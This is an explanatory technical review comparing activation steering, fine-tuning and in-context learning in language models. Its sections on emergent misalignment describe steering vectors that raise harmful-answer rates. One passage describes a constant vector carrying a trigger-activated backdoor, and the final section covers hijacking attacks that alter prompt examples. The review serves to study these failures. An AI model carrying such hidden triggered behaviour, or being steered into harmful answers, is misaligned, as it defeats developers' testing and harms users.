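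Steering is equivalent to changing a bias only if it adds the same vector at every token. Developers often steer only the last token of the prompt, or stop after the first few tokens of the response, which a fixed bias can't do. The equivalence also depends on where the vector is added. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares steering with BitFit, which fine-tunes only biases. BitFit usually acts before the layer adds its input back to its output, and steering usually acts afterwards, so the gradients differ. For example, a new bias in the attention step also affects the MLP in the same layer, while a vector added at the end of the layer doesn't.

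Most fine-tuning changes the weights W as well, and adding a constant vector can't reproduce that change in general. Suppose a layer has a single weight w, and fine-tuning moves it from 1 to 1.1. The output shifts by +0.1 when the input h is 1 and by −0.1 when h is −1. Adding a constant shifts both outputs by the same amount, so it can't produce both changes.

A constant works better when the inputs are similar. At h = 10 and h = 11, the same weight change raises the output by 1.0 and 1.1, and a constant of 1.05 is within 0.05 of both. But at h = −1, the weight change lowers the output by 0.1, so the constant is off by 1.15. Steering can therefore match fine-tuning closely on ordinary prompts but poorly on unusual ones, where a safety team most needs the match.

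### A small change to a gated MLP

Adila and colleagues get a closer match by letting the steering change depend on the input. They start from the gated MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

GLU(h) = W_d · (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

W_g and W_u each turn the input into a longer vector, φ is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W_d brings the result back to the original length.

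In a version with one number in place of each vector, all three weights equal to 1, and ReLU as φ, the output at h = 2 is 2 × 2 = 4. Steering h to 2.1 gives 4.41. The first-order estimate adds 0.2 for the path through W_g and 0.2 for the path through W_u, which makes 4.4. The error is small only because the change in h is small. Steering h to 3 gives 9, while the first-order estimate is 8.

Fine-tuning W_g and W_u from 1 to 1.05 also gives 4.41 at h = 2, so the two methods agree there. At h = 4, the fine-tuned MLP gives 17.64, but adding 0.1 to the input gives 16.81. The methods agree at both inputs only if the steering change is 0.05 times h.

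For full-sized vectors, Adila and colleagues compare the change in output from steering,

W_d · [(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

with the change from fine-tuning,

(ΔW_d) m + W_d · [(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

where a_g = W_g h, a_u = W_u h and m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u. Both formulas leave out terms that shrink with the square of the change. The square brackets have the same form, with W_g Δh in the place of ΔW_g h. That doesn't make them equal, since fine-tuning can choose ΔW_g and ΔW_u independently, while a single Δh has to pass through both matrices.

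The leftover term, (ΔW_d) m, comes from changing the MLP's last matrix, and steering the MLP's input produces no corresponding term. For example, if W_d writes only to the first of two output numbers, changing W_d can affect the second number but changing the MLP's input cannot. Adding the steering change after the MLP removes this obstacle because the change no longer has to pass through W_d.

### Where to steer

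A transformer block outputs the sum of its input, the attention output and the MLP output. Fine-tuning can also change the attention step, and an adjustment computed from the MLP output alone misses that change. Adila and colleagues examined a Llama model in which MLP outputs made up only 40% to 70% of the block's output by size. They therefore apply steering after the three terms are added, which they call post-block steering.

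They also prove a formula for how closely a linear adjustment after the block can reproduce one made to the MLP output. The relative squared error is a weighted average of sin² θ, where the angles θ compare how the block's output and the desired change vary across examples. If 90% of the change lies at an angle of zero and 10% at 30 degrees, the error is 2.5%. When the MLP always outputs zero, an adjustment that depends only on its output can only add a constant, while a post-block adjustment can still respond to the input.

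The method adds W₂φ(W₁h) to the activations h at every layer, where W₁ and W₂ are thin, trained matrices. The added vector depends on h, so it differs from token to token. This is steering in the sense that the original weights stay frozen, but it is more like LoRA than like adding a single fixed vector.

### What each method cannot express

Adila and colleagues' main separation result concerns a simplified layer, x + W₂F(x), with fixed features F. If F is ReLU and W₂ is 1, the layer outputs 2 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. Suppose a developer wants to keep the first output and change the second to −0.5.

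Fine-tuning W₂ gives x + α · ReLU(x), which is −1 at x = −1 for any α. Steering gives β · (x + ReLU(x)). Setting β to 0.5 gives the correct output of −0.5 at x = −1, but it also cuts the output at x = 1 from 2 to 1. Using both methods can give 0.5x + 1.5 · ReLU(x), which is correct at both inputs.

The result understates what real fine-tuning can do, because it holds the features fixed. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that produce the features, and in this example one more ReLU feature that responds to negative inputs would be enough. The experiments give moderate support for combining the methods. When trained together without restrictions, the weight change and the steering change tended to learn the same thing. When they were restricted to separate directions, the combination beat the better of its two parts in six of nine comparisons.

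### What the accuracy figures show

When post-block steering depended on the input, its average gap from full fine-tuning was 0.2% to 0.9% across six benchmarks of reading, common sense, mathematics and long nested lists. With one constant vector per layer, it fell short by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell short by 11.8 points on the nested-list task.

As with LoRA, similar scores don't show that the two models behave alike. On a set of yes/no questions, a small Llama model scored 88.2% after full fine-tuning and 86.2% with steering. If the two models never missed the same question, they would disagree on 25.6% of the questions. The six benchmarks also don't measure refusals, jailbreaks or rare harm, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge they did not study broader side effects.

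They also found that linear adapters did about as well as nonlinear ones, and they take this as support for the first-order analysis. The result supports the analysis less than it appears to, because a linear adapter can still make changes large enough for the neglected terms to matter.

### When a constant vector is enough

Other researchers have found constant vectors surprisingly effective. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only one vector per layer. The vectors raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full fine-tuning. Part of that gain may come from learning to put answers in a box, since the reward counted only boxed answers. Steering and full fine-tuning both raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66.0% to 87.2%.

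The two methods' results matched less closely on new problems. After both were trained on school mathematics, the steered Qwen model scored 48.7% on a harder benchmark and the fully fine-tuned one scored 40.8%. Steering did better in this case, but a developer who had tested only one of the models would have been wrong to expect the same score from the other.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, took six image generators that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, and fitted constant steering vectors that made each original model's predictions resemble the improved model's. These vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward. Using the average difference in activations between the two models as the vector recovered only 12% to 79%. So a good constant vector often existed, but it wasn't always the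 average change in activations from training.

One vector can help a model draw different requested words in different pictures because the later layers turn the constant into an effect that varies with the input. For example, the added 1 in ReLU(h + 1) raises the output from 1 to 2 at h = 1 but leaves it at 0 at h = −3. In one of the image generators, most of the vectors' effect depended on attention from the picture to the prompt's text. Blocking that attention removed most of the gain from both the vectors and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the two methods share a mechanism in image generation, but it doesn't show that they share one for refusals.

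Some fine-tunes of language models come close to adding a constant vector to the activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B to make it prefer risky choices, among other tasks. The changes LoRA made to the activations lay almost along one line for both related and unrelated text. Vectors extracted from LoRA reproduced some of its effects but generalised less well. On some tasks, repeated training runs produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, so similar behaviour did not imply the same internal change.

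A constant vector can carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made the model choose riskily after a trigger and safely otherwise, and it worked almost perfectly on held-out examples like those in training. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. A developer therefore can't rule out hidden conditional behaviour just because a steering vector is constant.

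### One formula for weights and activations

Xu and colleagues write weight updates, LoRA and steering as one expression for the change in a layer's output:

Δh = m₁ · ΔW · h + m₂ · Δb

Steering uses only the second term, LoRA only the first, and ordinary fine-tuning can use both. This is more a shared notation than a proof of equivalence. Only the first term depends on the input, and the example with w = 1.1 relies on that difference.

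The more informative part of their work measures preference and utility separately. For each prompt, they take two matching answers, one that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. *Preference* is the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. *Utility* is the log odds that the model gives one of the two answers, which indicates whether it still does the task. If the first answer's probability falls from 3% to 0.9% and the second's from 1% to 0.1%, preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20 and utility falls from −3.18 to −4.60. The model favours the trait more strongly but is less likely to give a sensible answer of either kind.

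Xu and colleagues varied the strength of a weight update, a LoRA update and a steering vector, each applied to one layer of a Gemma or Qwen model. All three produced much the same curves. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at first, then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. They suggest that large changes push activations out of the region that later layers learned to handle. Their formulas fit the curves very well, but they have eight or nine adjustable parameters per curve, so the good fit is weak evidence for that explanation.

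Both methods seem to share this failure, since a change that is too strong damages the model whether it acts on weights or activations. However, developers routinely choose the strength when steering, but they don't normally multiply the weight change from a finished fine-tune by 5. Xu and colleagues also say they left safety-critical content largely unexplored.

### Emergent misalignment by steering

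Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can also produce it.

They used LoRA to fine-tune six models on insecure code. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same coding requests and averaged the difference in activations to get a vector for each layer. They multiplied these vectors by 3 and added them to the original model's activations at a few layers while it processed a prompt and began its answer. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful and coherent answer to two sets of harmful requests.

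| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
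| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering produced harmful answers more often than fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm didn't come from merely disturbing the activations. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers.

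The result shows that a failure can pass from fine-tuning to steering, but the researchers built the vectors to copy a model they had already fine-tuned on bad data. It doesn't show that a vector made for a harmless purpose would have the same flaw. Cao and colleagues mention more independent evidence from Dunefsky and Cohan, who trained vectors directly to make a model write vulnerable code and found that the vectors also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cao and colleagues also cite another group that found its steering vectors had little effect outside the original domain.

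The steered model also doesn't faithfully copy the fine-tuned one. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, vectors at their natural strength of 1 produced harmful answers 0.3% of the time. The rate rose to 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, but the zero doesn't show that the model was safe, because only 4 of its 313 answers were coherent. The Llama results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests of the source model, because the fine-tuned Llama gave fewer harmful answers on StrongREJECT than the original, yet vectors taken from it raised the rate to 20.5%.

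The benchmarks do not fully show what the vectors changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a plain loss of refusals. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of direct harmful requests, so a model that has merely stopped refusing scores badly on both. One HEx-PHI category is malware, which is close to the insecure code used in training. Domingues and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which bad behaviours they showed, so the steered and fine-tuned models might have failed in different ways even if their rates had been equal.

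### Steering that works on average and fails on particular prompts

A steering vector that strengthens a trait on average can weaken it on many individual prompts. Suppose steering moves a model 2 units towards the intended answer on 60 of 100 prompts and 1 unit away from it on the other 40. The average gain is 0.8 units, although steering moved the model in the wrong direction on 40% of the prompts.

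*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering vectors varied greatly between inputs and, for several concepts, didn't persist after reasonable changes to the prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering moved between 29% and 43% of test samples in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts the range for individual datasets at 3% to 50%.

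Fine-tuning can also have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, so these figures alone don't distinguish the two methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the methods directly in *AxBench*. They asked two Gemma-2 models to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

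| Method | What it changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by an amount that depends on the input | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, through thin matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, with an averaged vector | 0.239 |

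Wu and colleagues count LoReFT among the fine-tuning methods, but it leaves the original weights frozen and edits activations, much as post-block steering does, and it beat LoRA. The large drop in the table is therefore between flexible edits and a single averaged vector, rather than between weights and activations. This also explains how Adila and colleagues could report near-equality with fine-tuning while *AxBench* found most steering methods far behind, since they tested different methods under the name "steering".

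### How strong is too strong?

In *AxBench*, larger vectors made every steering method worse at following instructions. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that steering works only up to a certain strength, beyond which the model produces gibberish.

Milder damage is harder to notice. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chose steering settings that improved a behaviour while keeping the loss of capability within a limit, then checked them on new data. Only 37.5% of the settings still met both conditions when the limit was 1%, and 72.7% did when it was 3%. Even settings that passed could harm abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover. A developer who replaces a fine-tuned model with a steered one therefore needs to test more than the target behaviour and one or two general benchmarks.

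The effect of steering also depends on the model's earlier training, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they pushed Gemma's activations towards refusal.

### Switching it off

Switching off a steering vector restores the original model, but text the model wrote while steered stays in the conversation and can still influence later answers.

Whether fine-tuning is harder to undo than steering depends on how developers store the change. Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA and other detachable adapters as reversible too, since developers can keep them in a separate file. But a developer can also write a constant steering vector permanently into a bias, and someone who receives only those weights has no obvious way to remove it.

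As with best-of-n, any protection from a steering vector is lost when someone runs the weights without it. A vector can also make a model more harmful, which tests of the weights alone would miss. Qwen2.5-32B had a harmful-answer rate of 1.6% on StrongREJECT without steering and 57.5% with it. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system with its steering switched on.

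## Is learning from a prompt equivalent to gradient descent?

Neither steering nor prompting changes a model's weights. Yet a model that translates a new word after reading a few examples in its prompt seems to have learned something, and researchers have tried to show that this learning is a form of gradient descent.

Researchers have proved three different claims, each under its own assumptions. The first is that a transformer can have weights that make it carry out a gradient step on the examples in its prompt. The second is that attention has the same algebraic form as a layer that gradient descent has updated. The third is that for any given prompt and query, some change to the weights would have the same effect as the prompt. Only experiments can show whether GPT or Llama models do anything like gradient descent when they read a prompt.

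### Attention that carries out a gradient step

An attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with each key and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. In transformers used in practice, the softmax function first turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the dot products directly.

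In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues apply linear attention to linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, followed by a new input x. Suppose a linear model starts with weights W₀ and takes one gradient step on these examples, with half the mean squared error as its loss and a step size of η. Its prediction for x changes by

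−(η / N) · Σ (W₀x_i − y_i)(x_i · x)

The gradient step changes the prediction by a scaled sum over the examples, where each term is an error times a dot product. Linear attention can compute this sum. The construction sets the query and key matrices to keep a token's input and drop its label, and the value matrix to compute the error W₀x_i − y_i. A final matrix multiplies the sum by η / N. The layer then makes the same change to the prediction as the gradient step, apart from a minus sign that the model's output step removes.

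Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, the new input is 3, W₀ is 0 and η is 0.1. The gradient is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = −5, so gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.5 and predicts 1.5. Linear attention multiplies the label 2 by 1 × 3 and the label 4 by 2 × 3, and adds the results to get 6 + 24 = 30. Multiplying by 0.1 / 2 gives the same prediction, 1.5.

The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new predictions, 0.5 and 1, from the labels, which leaves errors of 1.5 and 3. A second layer with the same weights takes the second gradient step, which moves the implied weight from 0.5 to 0.875. A stack of K such layers therefore carries out K steps.

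This equality does not hold with softmax. With the same keys and queries, softmax would put about 5% of the weight on the label 2 and 95% on the label 4, for a weighted average of 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can never reach 6, the right answer if y is always twice x.

### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, each with ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training.

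Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step so that the next step works better. With softmax attention and a standard transformer's normalisation layers, the match was weaker and needed small changes to the design.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove what the best single layer does. If the inputs and the true weights follow bell curves, the training loss is lowest when the layer carries out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, the step size is

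1 / (λ(n + 1)/n + T/n)

where n is the number of examples and T is the total variance over all directions. Suppose the variances are 4 and 1. With ten examples, the step sizes are 0.20 and 0.63. With two examples they are 0.12 and 0.25, so the layer moves more cautiously when it has less evidence. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) also proves that a single gradient step is optimal for one layer of linear attention.

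The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues prove that some critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero, correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They also report experiments with three layers that agree with this, but they don't prove that these points are the best possible or that training always reaches them.

Training fixes the step size, so even a layer that matches gradient descent exactly can do badly on unusual prompts. With one input of variance 1 and ten examples, the best step size is 0.83, and one step recovers about 83% of the true weight. If a prompt's inputs are twice as large, the same step size gives 3.3 times the true weight. Someone running gradient descent on those examples could choose a smaller step and repeat it until the error was small. The layer takes only one step of fixed size, so it isn't as reliable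 as gradient descent run to the end.

Linear attention can also carry out algorithms other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with masked linear attention that computes the exact least-squares solution for a simple regression. For the two examples above, that solution is a weight of 2 and a prediction of 6. The single gradient step was far from this solution.

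### Attention written as a weight change

Regression with hand-picked tokens is far from language. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, make a more general claim, based on what they call the *dual form* of attention. Each gradient step on a linear layer adds a matrix to its weights, made from an error signal e_i and the training input x_i. For a new input q, the trained layer's output is

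W₀q + Σ e_i (x_i · q)

The part of linear attention that comes from the examples in a prompt is

Σ v_i (k_i · q)

where k_i and v_i are their keys and values. The two sums have the same form, with keys in place of training inputs and values in place of error signals. One can therefore describe the prompt as adding a matrix to the layer's weights, and Dai and colleagues describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

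The algebra is correct, but it holds for any values, so any text in the prompt adds a matrix in the same way, even text that contains no examples. The value matrix computes a real prediction error in the regression construction, but in a language model it comes from pretraining, and nothing in the dual form makes the values point towards a lower loss on the examples.

The dual form also omits softmax. With keys of 1 and 2 and values of 2 and 4, softmax attention outputs about 3.9 for a query of 3 and 2.1 for a query of −3. A single weight multiplied by the query would have to be about 1.3 to produce the first output and −0.7 to produce the second, so with softmax, the weight change that replaces the prompt depends on the query.

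### Tests on language models from 2022 to 2024

Dai and colleagues backed their claim with experiments on two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 32 labelled examples from one of six classification tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and trained on each example once, in the same order as in the prompt.

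Among the questions that fine-tuning corrected, the prompt also corrected 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. This overlap partly reflects how accurate prompting was. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 92.7% with the examples in its prompt, so the 91.8% overlap on that task is about what one would expect if the two methods had no special link. The two methods don't produce the same policy, since fine-tuning scored only 73.9% on SST2 and prompting was more accurate in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

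Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the output of the attention layers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarities were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about zero for random changes.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) identifies a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every vector to the same length before computing the changes, so part of the original vector remained in both changes and made them look alike. For example, separately adding two unrelated random vectors to the original, each √3 times its length, gives a similarity of 0.25, which is higher than either reported average. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

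Deutch and colleagues then ran the test on models with random weights, which can't learn from examples in a prompt. On the corrected measure, trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five tasks. On a second measure, based on changes in the attention weights, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained model 0.15, but most of that difference came from one task. The similarity that Dai and colleagues found is therefore poor evidence about in-context learning.

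There is also a structural reason to expect a difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on all the later ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. This raised the corrected similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. (The regression construction avoids the problem, because there the gradient step applies to a small linear model inside the transformer and not to the transformer itself.)

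Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the outputs of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, when prompted with one to eight examples and when fine-tuned on the same examples. In most settings, prompting was more accurate and improved faster as they added examples. On AGNews, a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and took 512 to reach 69%.

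In the paper's tests, prompting was highly sensitive to the order of the examples. A gradient step on the whole set ignores order because it uses the average loss. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time can depend on order, but they did so much less than prompting.

Two of their other arguments are weaker. First, they found little overlap between the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. But they found similarly little overlap between most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings, so a low score doesn't by itself indicate a different kind of learning. Second, they note that the regression construction would need over 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices to be zero, and that LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. But rotating a model's internal vectors can make those zeros nonzero without changing any output, as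 in the rotation experiments on LLaMA-2, so a model could carry out the same step with dense matrices.

This is good evidence that putting examples in a prompt doesn't have the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on them. It is weaker evidence on whether a language model runs gradient descent on a smaller model inside it. Shen and colleagues looked for one by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a middle or late layer, and the gap remained, but they couldn't search every part of the network. They also cite earlier work on regression in which small transformers behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares.

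### A patch for one query

Most work from 2025 onwards has taken a different approach. Dherin and colleagues prove a single-query identity that holds whichever algorithm the model runs and allows softmax.

After attention, a transformer layer passes its result to the MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for a query without the context, and a_C the output with it. The MLP gives the same result in both cases if some matrix M satisfies

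(W + M)a = W a_C, or equivalently M a = W(a_C − a)

Many matrices do. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

M = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the matrix by a gives W(a_C − a), as required, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The formula fails only if a is zero. The matrix has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here aᵀ.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, the attention output is (1, 0) without the context, and it is (1, 1) with the context. The difference is (0, 1), so

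M = [0 0; 1 0] and W + M = [1 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The patched matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the MLP receives exactly what it would have received with the prompt in place.

Another query might have an attention output of (0, 1) without the context. The patched matrix maps (0, 1) to itself, as W does, so the patch does nothing. By the theorem, this happens for every output at right angles to a. The real prompt might well have affected this query. If the prompt also adds (0, 1) here, the MLP should receive (0, 2).

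Another rank-one patch, [0 0; 1 1], also turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), but it turns (0, 1) into (0, 2). Both patches are exact for the first query, but they give different outputs for the second. Requiring M to be as small as possible selects one of them, but that requirement is a mathematical convention, not a fact about how the model uses its prompt.

Suppose a system prompt makes a model refuse a request for a dangerous recipe. A patch can reproduce the model's response to that request exactly, but it isn't guaranteed to reproduce the response to another request, even one that asks for the same thing in different words.

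### Patches in modern models

Real transformers also add the attention output back in after the MLP, so a patch to W alone isn't enough. Dherin and colleagues therefore also change the MLP's final bias. In a 10-layer model trained on regression, the patched model without the context matched the original model with the context to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* extends the patch to every layer, to layers that normalise their inputs, and to every token position, though each position needs its own patch.

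Many current models have no such biases and use gated MLPs with two input matrices. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* how to patch Gemma models by making a rank-one change to each input matrix and adjusting a vector that scales the MLP's output. They also prove that an exact patch exists if changes to the parameters can cancel any change in the MLP's input and add any change to its output. This result covers Llama, Mistral, Qwen and models that split the MLP into several experts.

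They tested the patches on Gemma 3 by asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model chose the same tokens without the prompt as the original model did with it. With the 16-bit format that many deployed models use, agreement fell to 87.5% because the formula divides by some very small numbers. A more stable version of the patch restored agreement to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the prompt and on a Falcon model.

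The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about learning. To compute the patches for each new token, the program runs the original model with the full prompt and records the output of every layer. Goldwaser and colleagues state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out such a learning algorithm.

### Why the form of gradient descent proves little

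Dherin and colleagues can write the token-by-token growth of a patch as gradient descent only because the same algebra works for any sequence of changes. For example, suppose a single weight takes the randomly chosen values 1, 4 and 2. The changes are +3 and −2. With a step size of 1, the first is a gradient step on the loss −3w, whose slope is −3, and the second is a gradient step on the loss 2w, whose slope is 2. Neither loss has a minimum or measures success at anything. The same algebra works for matrices.

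The patch identity is just as general because it holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including the random ones a model has before training. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. The identity can't explain why trained models learn tasks from their prompts, because it is also true of untrained models, which can't do this.

Dherin and colleagues therefore look for cases in which the loss is meaningful. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, their steps become gradient descent on the squared error, as in the regression construction. They also took a transformer trained on regression and compared its patches with real fine-tuning on the same examples. Both lowered the test error at a similar rate, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence than the algebra alone, but the model was trained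 only on regression problems, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen and colleagues had made the same objection to earlier work.

### One patch for every query

A fixed patch that replaces the prompt altogether would be more useful, but in general no exact one exists. To extend the example, suppose the prompt adds (0, 1) to the attention output of every query, and the outputs without it are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The patch [0 0; 1 1] is right for the first two but adds (0, 2) to the third. The least-squares patch, [0 0; ⅔ ⅔], adds two thirds of the right amount to the first two and four thirds to the third. A change to the bias would work perfectly here, as a constant steering vector does, but only because the example assumes that the prompt affects every query in the same way.

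Dherin and colleagues used least squares to fit fixed patches for a one-layer transformer trained on regression. They fitted the patches to between 1 and 100 queries and tested them on 100 new ones. Patches fitted to a few queries worked well on those queries but poorly on new ones. With more queries, the gap narrowed and the patched model came close to the model with the context.

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried this with the language model Gemma 3 1B. They ran it on a handful of examples with and without an instruction and recorded how the attention outputs differed. They averaged the differences to get a vector, as one would for a difference-in-means steering vector, and used least squares to get the matrix changes. They then removed the instruction and tested the patched model on new inputs.

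| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French words to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Countries to capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a value in a made-up dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, so they may overstate accuracy. The arithmetic scores are the best over ten rounds of patching, each tested on 20 problems. The patch also worked well for rewriting toxic comments politely. It left 6.2% of them toxic, compared to 6.7% with the prompt and 90.5% before rewriting. However, the rewritten comments kept somewhat less of the original meaning.

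A fixed patch can work nearly as well as a prompt when the instruction calls for a simple operation on every input. The patch did much worse on capitals, where the patched model lost about two fifths of its correct answers. A developer who had tried the method only on arithmetic would not have expected this drop.

The dictionary task shows how narrow the match can be. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted the patch with questions in a few fixed forms, such as asking for the value of an entry. When they reworded the questions, for example by asking what the dictionary stores under a key, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% with four. They attributed the drop to overfitting to the wording of the questions. Shen and colleagues also cited overfitting to explain why fine-tuning LLaMA on a few examples worked so poorly.

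## Do robustness and failure modes carry over between prompting and training?

A one-layer linear transformer trained on regression carries out a gradient step on the examples in its prompt. It also fails in the same way as a gradient step, as expected if the equivalence covers weaknesses as well as abilities. In larger models, the failures of prompting and training match much less closely.

### One altered example

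*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studied *hijacking attacks*, in which someone alters examples in a prompt to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Each prompt had 40 examples, and each example consisted of 20 numbers and a label that was a weighted sum of them. The weights changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer them from the examples.

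An attacker can provably make the one-layer linear transformer predict any number by altering a single example. The attacker can change only the label of an example with an ordinary input, or only the input of an example with a nonzero label.

The regression prompt, for example, contains the examples x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. For a new input of 3, one gradient step with a step size of 0.1 predicts 0.15 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1.5. An attacker can raise the prediction to 15 by changing the second label from 4 to 49, which makes the sum in brackets 100. Any other target is just as easy to reach, because the prediction changes in proportion to the label and the calculation doesn't discard outliers.

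The theorem assumes idealised training, but it holds at every stage of that training, so stopping early or training longer doesn't help. The same attack formulas also worked on linear transformers trained in the ordinary way.

### Using attacks to compare algorithms

Two models that run the same algorithm should give the same wrong answer when attacked. With the altered label of 49, exact least squares finds a weight of 20 and predicts 60. Least squares and the gradient step are both badly wrong, but only the gradient step gives the answer the attacker wanted.

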